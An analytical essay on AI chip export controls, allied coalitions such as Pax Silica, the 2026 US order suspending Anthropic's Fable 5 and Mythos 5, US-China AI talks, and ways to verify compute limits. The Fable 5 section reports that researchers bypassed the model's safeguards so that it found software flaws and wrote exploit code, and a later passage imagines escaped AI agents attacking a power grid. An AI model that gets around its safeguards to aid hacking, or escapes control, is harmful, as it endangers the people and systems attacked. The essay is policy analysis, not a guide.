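In 1949 the United States and its West European allies created CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc and later from China. It met in Paris, operated without a treaty, and eventually had 17 members: the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. Members agreed on lists of restricted goods, and each enforced the lists under its own law. A member needed the consent of all the others to make an exception, so Belgium could in principle block an American sale.

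The United States could offer aid in return. The Marshall Plan gave Western Europe about $13 billion, and the Battle Act of 1951 threatened to cut off American aid to any country that knowingly shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc. Presidents made exceptions and never carried out the threat, but governments that needed American money to rebuild had a strong reason to cooperate.

That leverage shrank as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain dropped the rules that restricted trade with China more than trade with the Soviet Union, and other members followed. In June 1982 President Reagan barred European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. His legal claim was much the same as the one behind today's foreign direct product rule. Even Margaret Thatcher's government ordered British companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan gave way in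 November.

Companies also cheated. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Congress later banned imports from the two firms for three years. The United States didn't always set a good example either. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow were better, it asked for more exceptions than any other member.

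CoCom lasted until 1994, but its members faced a Soviet army in the middle of Europe and had few sales to the Soviet bloc to lose. China, by contrast, is one of the largest markets for almost every company in the chip supply chain. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia, requires every member's agreement to change its control lists, and gives no member a veto over another's sales. The United States has therefore negotiated its chip controls with a few governments at a time.

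### Dutch and Japanese machines

Washington first targeted extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes. The Dutch government had licensed the sale of one to a Chinese customer, but it let the licence lapse in 2019 after heavy lobbying by the first Trump administration.

The October 2022 rules created a larger problem because American toolmakers immediately lost Chinese orders that ASML and Tokyo Electron could still fill. In January 2023, after months of talks, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict their companies too. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect that July. Dutch controls on the more advanced "immersion" machines, which project the circuit pattern through a thin layer of water, followed in September.

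Chinese factories therefore had almost 11 months to buy what they could. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023. Some of that increase came from a backlog of old orders, but the delay also helped China stock up.

The United States paid no money for this cooperation, but it could make a strong threat because ASML's machines contain American parts, including light sources from ASML's San Diego subsidiary. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that American officials had warned allies they might apply the foreign direct product rule to toolmakers that kept serving China. When BIS extended the rule to foreign tools that December, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had adopted their own controls, but not South Korea. As a reward for cooperating, Dutch and Japanese officials, rather than American ones, would decide on their companies' licences.

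ASML has never delivered an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. It has needed a Dutch licence to export nearly all of its immersion machines since September 2024, when the Dutch government extended its licensing requirement to two older models. ASML can sell simpler machines without a licence, and China still accounted for about a third of its machine sales in 2025. The pending MATCH Act would restrict sales to China further, whether or not the Dutch government agreed.

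In 2022 the United States could tell its allies that it was asking American companies to give up sales to China too. That argument is weaker now that Washington lets Nvidia sell some AI chips there. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg had to defend that decision in December 2025 while launching a new partnership on AI supply chains, as Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports. A Dutch minister would have trouble explaining to ASML's workers why Nvidia may sell chips to China but ASML may not sell lithography machines there, even though there is a case for treating the two exports differently. A chip gives China a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine lets it make chips for years.

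### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The new partnership, Pax Silica, covers minerals, energy, chips, data centres and AI models. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed its declaration at the launch: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Other accounts give nine or eleven founders. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* includes the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the founders, but Helberg told the Hudson Institute that the Emirates and Qatar joined only in January. India and the Philippines joined over the next few months, and ITIF counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

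The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. Members "recognize", "encourage", "support" and "seek" various kinds of cooperation. They accept the importance of working together to enforce their own rules on sensitive technology, and they "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. They also hope to work together on frontier models, among other things. But the text contains no quantities, deadlines, penalties or common list of restricted goods, and no member can block another's exports.

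The European Commission signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU on 25 June 2026. *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (European Commission, 2026) presents the decision as a way to strengthen supply chains and support Europe's "tech sovereignty". It also mentions a new package of measures to build up Europe's own chip industry, so the EU was joining an American partnership while preparing to depend on it less. According to the Elcano Royal Institute, Europe's lack of a cohesive chip policy weakens the bargaining power it gets from controlling lithography.

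At the same summit in Washington, 35 governments signed a looser statement on "AI opportunity", according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026).

A smaller group went further in San Francisco on 15 November. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) quotes the State Department's list of ten signatories: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. They agreed on broad definitions of the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect. They also proposed five working groups, on policies that favour innovation, AI in important industries, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and AI security and resilience.

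The agreement is more specific than the founding declaration, but it is still a political statement. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that it creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Taiwan, home to TSMC, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, have not signed it, and neither has the EU.

Pax Silica's members have not received much money. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a fund for the group, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of this Congress had approved or how much had been spent. Even the full amount would be about 2% of the Marshall Plan, without adjusting for more than 70 years of inflation.

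Singapore's experience shows that membership gives little protection from new US export controls. It was a founding member and signed the San Francisco declaration on 15 November. The next day, BIS announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips there. BIS had reason for concern because Megaspeed is a Singaporean company, but an ally that learns of a new restriction the day after signing a pact on trusted supply chains may doubt the pact's value.

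Governments also need their own voters' consent. The Philippines has offered 4,000 acres for the first industrial hub under Pax Silica, according to Asia Society (2026). *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting against the hub as the ten governments signed the pact in San Francisco.

### Must partners choose?

In July 2026 Xi Jinping launched a rival group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June, also signed WAICO's founding agreement and is the only country known to belong to both.

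Washington's reaction came to light in August. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, relays a Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to the 35 governments that had signed the June statement. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," officials wrote. They called signing Pax Silica a commitment, not a "membership subscription", and wrote that governments could not also belong to a rival framework. The draft does not name China. Reuters could not find out when the State Department would send the letter or whether the wording would change first.

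A US official told Reuters that it was hard to see how a country could be a trusted partner in one technology ecosystem while joining an initiative China designed to promote a competing vision of AI. The worry is reasonable if members share secrets. Kazakhstan's choice matters because it could pass on what it learned and because it has minerals that chipmakers need.

Kazakhstan also has reasonable arguments for joining both the American and Chinese initiatives. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* explains that the country needs technology from both superpowers and hopes to influence how AI is governed. In July, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told a conference in Shanghai that no state should be limited to using AI that others have built. In late October, two months after the leak, RUSI still described Kazakhstan as a member of both initiatives.

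The letter would ask a government to give up Chinese technology, or at least a seat in a Chinese organisation, to join a group whose founding text contains no enforceable promises. CoCom members, by contrast, got aid, NATO's protection and a veto. Many countries would understandably rather wait. According to Asia Society, only two Southeast Asian countries, the Philippines and Singapore, had joined Pax Silica by June. China encourages the doubters. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the November signatories "an exclusive small circle" and accuses them of blockading the AI supply chain.

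### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, including its own employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes no exception for citizens of allied countries. The AI Diffusion Rule had given 18 allies better terms than China, but this order treated allied and Chinese nationals alike.

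Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

The government imposed the export controls because Amazon's security researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive had told the treasury secretary, according to Rasser (2026) in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, but officials later accused Anthropic of recklessness. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround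 that opened up the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

Anthropic disputes this. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's method led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence. But even if officials were right about the danger, the order was poorly suited to it. An American criminal could use Amazon's method as easily as a foreign one, and a rule about nationality would not have stopped him even if Anthropic had been able to check passports.

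For legal authority, Lutnick relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule, § 744.22(b), that BIS can invoke by letter, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*. The rule covers goods and technology that might reach foreign military intelligence agencies.

It is unsettled whether either provision covers a chatbot. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis for the point that the software never leaves the country when a foreigner types a question to a model on an American server. BIS had long taken a similar view of rented computing power, which is partly why its November rule on remote access regulates shipments of chips. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the order went beyond every law the government could rely on. The government withdrew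 the order a week later.

On 26 June officials let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. DW reports that, in a letter Reuters saw, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to detect and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He added that he could bring the restrictions back if circumstances changed or the company did not keep these commitments.

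Anthropic also trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also stops harmless programming requests more often. It offered the US government earlier access to new models, significant computing power for testing and research, and its threat reports before publication. Anthropic got its models back by making commitments to Washington, and other governments had no part in the deal.

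The order departed from the administration's own plan. Ten days earlier, President Trump had set up a voluntary system under which the government could vet new models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). Later in June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls both episodes improvised regulation. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under President George W. Bush, said on LinkedIn that the administration's record showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

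### How allies responded

Allied governments continued to cooperate with the United States. Mark Carney reportedly accepted an American-led coalition within about a week of the order. The EU and several other governments joined Pax Silica on 25 June, when Europeans still could not use Fable 5. Japan and South Korea signed the San Francisco declaration in November. These governments seem to have concluded that they needed American AI, or at least that they would be treated better inside an American group than outside it.

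Allies also kept working on alternatives. The European Commission opened bidding for its gigafactories a month after the ban ended. It had planned them long before, so the ban cannot have been the cause, but it probably made the spending easier to defend. A second supplier is a form of insurance. If losing American models would cost a country €10 billion, and keeping a substitute ready would cost €500 million a year and prevent the whole loss, the substitute is worth paying for when the chance of a cut-off in any year is above 5%. In May 2026 a finance minister could have called that estimate alarmist, but by July the United States had cut off access once, without warning, over a problem that it settled in less than three weeks.

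The government's defenders could reply that 18 days is short, that Americans lost access too, and that a government must be able to act fast when it believes its country's newest technology is dangerous. Anthropic also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models. But an ally that plans to run its hospitals or cyber defences on an American model will care less about how long this interruption lasted than about whether it could have predicted it or appealed to anyone. The return of Mythos 5 was also a bad sign, because American organisations regained access first, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government to readmit more of the foreign partners in the same programme.

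### Pacts on chips and pacts on safety

The proposed coalition designs mostly combine control over chips with common safety rules. No existing agreement does both.

Pax Silica comes closest to common chip controls, but its members are less inclined to agree on strict safety rules. In the June statement, the 35 governments committed themselves to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). One of the five working groups from November covers pro-innovation policies. The group on security and resilience might eventually take up model testing, but the declaration is mostly about theft, sabotage and dependence on unreliable suppliers.

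A coalition would also need safety commitments like those in the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November 2026, The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to alert one another about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

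| Arrangement | Does the United States take part? | What members agreed to do | What happens if one does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Yes | Hold back listed exports unless all members consented | Possible loss of American aid, and later penalties for companies |
| Dutch and Japanese tool controls | Yes, through its own controls | License sales of advanced chipmaking tools | The United States could apply its rules to their companies |
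| Pax Silica | Yes | Cooperate on supply chains and on enforcing their own rules | Nothing in the declaration, though a draft letter treats membership of a rival group as incompatible |
| Paris Call | No | Allow outside testing where appropriate and share incident alerts | Nothing |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed the Paris Call although the American government did not, so it covers some American developers. That is useful as long as Washington does not object. If Anthropic had promised to show Mythos 5 to French testers on 15 June, the export order would have forbidden it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and the institute's foreign staff would have lost access along with everyone else.

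The split also weakens each agreement. Countries that sign the Paris Call have no common control over chips, so they cannot jointly use chips to reward careful developers or stop careless ones. Pax Silica's members together control most of the chokepoints, but the only thing they have agreed they want developers to do with their chips is keep them away from rivals.

### What would make an American promise believable

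Promises from one administration will not be enough. The current administration reversed itself on the H20 within three months, and a new president can cancel an executive agreement or withdraw from many treaties. A law would be harder to undo. Rasser proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security of frontier models. It would have emergency powers designed for the purpose, protection against political pressure, and eventually mutual recognition with allies. Such an agency could start with a narrow remedy, such as making a company fix one safeguard, before shutting down a model. Under mutual recognition, American officials might accept tests by Britain's institute, and British officials might accept American tests.

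For allies, the details of such a law would matter more than the agency. Congress could require the government to notify allied governments, explain the danger to them in confidence, and treat their citizens as it treats Americans unless it had a specific reason not to. A court could then check whether officials had followed the rules. But a real flaw in a powerful hacking tool might not leave enough time to notify allies.

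Allies can rely more on what they physically hold. A country with its own copy of Fable 5 could not be cut off from it, but Anthropic will not hand out copies because thieves could steal them, and the American government would probably not allow it. Chips offer better security. Once Japan has 100,000 Nvidia chips in its own data centres, it can keep running open models on them even if Washington bans further sales. The designs that divide a frontier model's parameters among several governments are meant to offer similar security, if anyone can make them work.

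Allies' remaining reason to trust Washington is that the United States needs them too. South Korea could hold up American data centres by withholding memory chips, and the Dutch government could delay ASML's machines for new American factories. Both would lose a great deal of money, and South Korea also depends on American troops, so neither is likely to retaliate over an 18-day interruption, though they might over a permanent one. The risk of retaliation gives the United States a reason to avoid serious breaches of trust, but it does not prevent shorter or smaller ones.

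A coalition that fully guaranteed supply could not enforce its rules, because it could not cut anyone off. O'Keefe's plan, for example, depends on the threat that a country will lose its chips if it ignores the safety standards. A government can live with that threat because it can avoid the penalty by following the rules. But in June 2026 Britain and Japan lost Fable 5 without breaking any rule, and they could do nothing to get it back.

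## Is China racing, and could a deal be verified?

An agreement with China makes sense only if Beijing is not already committed to a race for superintelligence and each side can verify that the other keeps its promises. Evidence about China's intentions is easy to misread because the Chinese government and Chinese companies do not always want the same thing.

### What China says, funds and does

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, found that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Rendall and colleagues also see no Chinese race yet. They cite a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors on how technology companies act as "power brokers" in the supposed contest.

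This finding is a good reason to be suspicious of the story, but the story could be true even if only one side tells it. A government that wanted superintelligence for military reasons would probably not announce it. A very large programme would still need money, chips and electricity, so what China funds and builds is better evidence than what it says.

Official Chinese plans are mostly about using AI widely. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which set targets for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no date for AGI. A 2017 plan does set a goal of world leadership in AI by 2030, but it does not mention a race to superintelligence.

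Chinese officials also talk about restraint. At the September 2026 summit, Xi said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China gives up little by making these statements, since a country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the leader down.

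The Chinese state spends more visibly on chips than on frontier models. The third round of its national chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion). A national AI fund launched in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion), equal to three weeks of average 2026 spending by one large American technology company. The true total is certainly larger, because the two funds exclude cheap electricity, loans from state banks and help from local governments, such as the Beijing city government's backing of an institute for general AI since 2020. Even so, no publicly known program resembles the Manhattan Project.

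Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has long said that the company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point toward superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan on computing over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, an eighth of what the large American companies spend on average.

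Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) describes a White House memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to take frontier AI from American companies. If the allegation is true, it shows that Chinese organisations badly want to keep up. It is weaker evidence that they want to reach superintelligence first, because copying is more useful for keeping up than for getting ahead.

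China's behaviour over Nvidia's H200 chip suggests that it is not in an all-out race. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says there has been a "paucity of orders" for the chip as China tries to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese companies had reportedly asked for more than two million H200s by January. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the third quarter would amount to fewer than 100,000 chips if each sold for at least $25,000. American licensing explains part of the shortfall, but Beijing has also discouraged purchases. A government that expected superintelligence within two or three years would probably want every good chip it could get.

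This evidence suggests that the Chinese state wants self-sufficiency and widespread use of AI, while a few companies want to reach the frontier. An agreement would therefore require Beijing to restrain its companies. It has the power to do so. In 2020 it stopped the share sale of Ant Group, one of the country's largest financial technology companies, two days before trading was due to start. But Beijing could use the same power to turn those companies into a national project quickly. Much of the evidence that its aims are modest also dates from before 2026, when AI began to speed up its own development.

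### What came of the 2026 talks

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. They expect to meet again in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows Chinese technology, had predicted that negotiators would try to define basic terms, such as "frontier model" (reported in Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss slowing AI development as well.

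At the Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though they do not seem to have agreed on terminology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" for AI. But *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a Chinese government statement calling the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The White House's term is not evidence that the two countries are negotiating about superintelligence in the usual sense.

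The incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped and attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might think the attack was deliberate, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

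On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

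The main result from Shenzhen, according to Bessent, was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne quotes Bessent as saying once that the promise covers "any military decisions" and once that it covers "major military actions". A drone that chose its own target would break the first version but perhaps not the second.

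Such a promise is also very hard to check, because it concerns software inside military command systems. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in charge of launch decisions, citing the "dead hand" system that the Soviet Union built to automate part of its retaliation.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders also agreed to set up basic safeguards and discussed superintelligence without defining it. It is unclear whether the separate round of the AI dialogue due in November took place.

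China is willing to talk about AI risks with the United States, its main rival. Nobody knows whether it would accept limits on its own AI development, because the United States has not publicly proposed any that would bind both countries.

### Trading chips for limits

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They therefore propose that the United States be ready to throttle China's AI development by cutting off its chip supply, and use that threat to win a deal that limits both sides.

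Goldstein and Salib treat throttling as something to trade away. Amodei would instead keep export controls in place while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety, so China would slow down and stay behind.

A simple example shows why both the threat and the terms matter. Suppose Beijing values winning an open race at 80, losing it at 20, equal limits on both countries at 40, and permanent second place at 25:

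- If China has a 40% chance of winning the race, racing is worth 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 20 = 44, so it refuses both deals.
- If throttling cuts that chance to 20%, racing is worth 32. China now accepts equal limits but still refuses second place.
- If Chinese factories bring the chance back up to 35%, racing is worth 41, and China refuses again.

Critics of throttling worry about the third case. A threat to cut off chips would confirm the Chinese belief that the United States wants to hold China back, and would give Beijing another reason to make its own chips. Asia Times (2026) reports that, before the September summit, Chinese commentators already expected Washington to tighten its controls further. If Beijing expects tighter controls whatever it does, it has little reason to make concessions.

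The American government has done little to change that expectation. It announced its restrictions on remote access three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and there is no public sign that it offered to lift them in return for anything. It has also changed its policy on the H20 and H200 so often that a promise to relax controls might be no more believable than a threat to tighten them.

China can make threats too. In October 2025, its controls on rare earths helped persuade Washington to suspend a rule that extended export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. A serious attempt to restrict China's supply of chips could end in a similar truce, with chip sales resuming and no limits on AI.

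The objection about self-sufficiency is weaker than it sounds, at least for the next few years. China is already trying to replace American chips, so a new threat can add only so much to that effort, and shortages of memory and advanced chipmaking machines limit how fast it can go. Throttling could therefore work for a while, but the leverage shrinks as Chinese factories improve. Washington would also have to accept an agreement that gives up part of the American lead, which it has so far refused even to discuss.

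### Counting and finding the chips

An agreement to limit AI training would need **verification**, meaning ways for each party to check that the other is complying. Counting chips is much easier than measuring a model's abilities, so most proposals start with a register of chips.

Every chip would have a serial number, and a shared database would record its maker, owner and location. Each sale would add an entry, giving inspectors what Al Ramiah and colleagues call a chain of custody. Inspectors could also compare the database with the supply of key parts. If memory makers had sold enough high-bandwidth memory for a million chips but the database listed only 900,000, inspectors would know to look for another 100,000.

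A register works best for future chips. The world already had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and smugglers have hidden several hundred thousand of China's. If a treaty banned training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, about 7,900 H100s could break that limit in a year. A register that missed 1% of the world's chips would therefore leave enough for 25 secret projects. China would also have to open the records of Huawei and its suppliers, because Nvidia and TSMC have no records of chips made entirely in China.

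The next step is to check that registered chips are where their owners say they are. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that no other chip has. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the reply comes back within two thousandths, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. A chip moved from Singapore to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 thousandths of a second to answer a server in Singapore. Delaying the reply could make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

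Nvidia announced software of this kind in December 2025, as an option for its customers. It cannot find a chip that its owner has disconnected, and it does not show who is using a chip or for what. China will also not easily trust a system the United States built to enforce export controls. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip, after American lawmakers had proposed putting tracking into exported chips. China might, however, accept location checks under a treaty it helped to design.

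Inspectors can use electricity use to find chips that are not in the register. They can look for large power connections and cooling equipment in satellite images, and for the heat that data centres give off. Epoch AI's estimate for the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia shows that outsiders can do this without the owner's help. A site's electricity use shows roughly how many chips it could hold, but not what they are computing.

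### Checking what the chips are doing

At a declared data centre, inspectors could put monitoring devices on the cables between groups of chips. Chips that train one model together have to exchange a lot of data. A trillion-parameter model takes up about two terabytes, and the groups may have to share updates of that size repeatedly, while a thousand-word answer to a customer takes up only about six kilobytes. If the groups could send each other only small amounts of data, they could still serve customers but would struggle to train a frontier model together.

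Newer training methods weaken this check because they exchange data less often. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from its own attempts, weakens it further. Much of that work is generating answers, which looks a lot like serving customers from the outside.

Inspectors would therefore also need to visit, but they would not have to examine every chip. If a data centre used 1% of its chips for a forbidden training run, the chance that a random sample of 300 chips included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it used only 0.1%, the chance would fall to about 26%.

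To find out what a chip has been doing, inspectors need a record that the owner cannot fake. In one method, the developer saves copies of the model throughout training, and inspectors repeat a few randomly chosen stretches to see whether they get the same result. Researchers have tested versions of this on small models, and others have found ways to forge the records. Developers would also worry that inspectors might steal their methods, and militaries would be especially reluctant to let foreigners into their data centres.

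Chips could instead enforce the limits themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless their owner regularly obtains a new licence, and chips that can communicate quickly with only a fixed set of others, so that nobody can join them into a larger cluster. They accept that such hardware changes are not ready to use. The changes would also not affect the millions of chips already in data centres.

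### Small sites and better algorithms

A government that tried to cheat by putting its chips in an undeclared building would have to choose between speed and secrecy. To perform 10²⁶ operations in a month, it would need about 95,000 H100s and nearly 120 megawatts, which would be hard to hide. With 7,900 chips it would need only about 10 megawatts, but the work would take a year, and inspectors would have that long to find the site or hear from someone who worked there.

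Better algorithms make hiding easier every year. If they continue to reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability sixfold a year, the same model becomes much cheaper to train in secret:

| Years after the agreement | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed to finish in a year | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 7,900 | 10 megawatts |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 | 1.7 megawatts |
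| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 220 | 0.3 megawatts |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 37 | 0.05 megawatts |

By the third year, the project would fit in a single room. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that a panel of experts should keep lowering the limit, guided by tests of what models can do. When a new model matched an older one with a tenth of the compute, the panel would know the limit had become too loose. But the panel could adjust only for algorithms it knew about, and a government could keep its best ones secret. Each reduction would also bring more universities and ordinary businesses under inspection.

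The table is probably too pessimistic about an agreement that otherwise works well. Developers need a lot of compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so limits on large clusters should slow algorithmic progress too. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted also restricts research into more efficient training, and requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. A cluster just below that size would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the draft's limit for training. But restrictions on research would be much harder to verify than restrictions on chips, because a researcher can work out a new idea on paper.

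Inspectors could use some of these methods now, including satellite searches, registers of new chips and location checks on chips whose owners agree to them. Together, these would probably detect a secret programme on the scale of the largest American data centres. Nobody has yet tested the whole system against a government determined to cheat.
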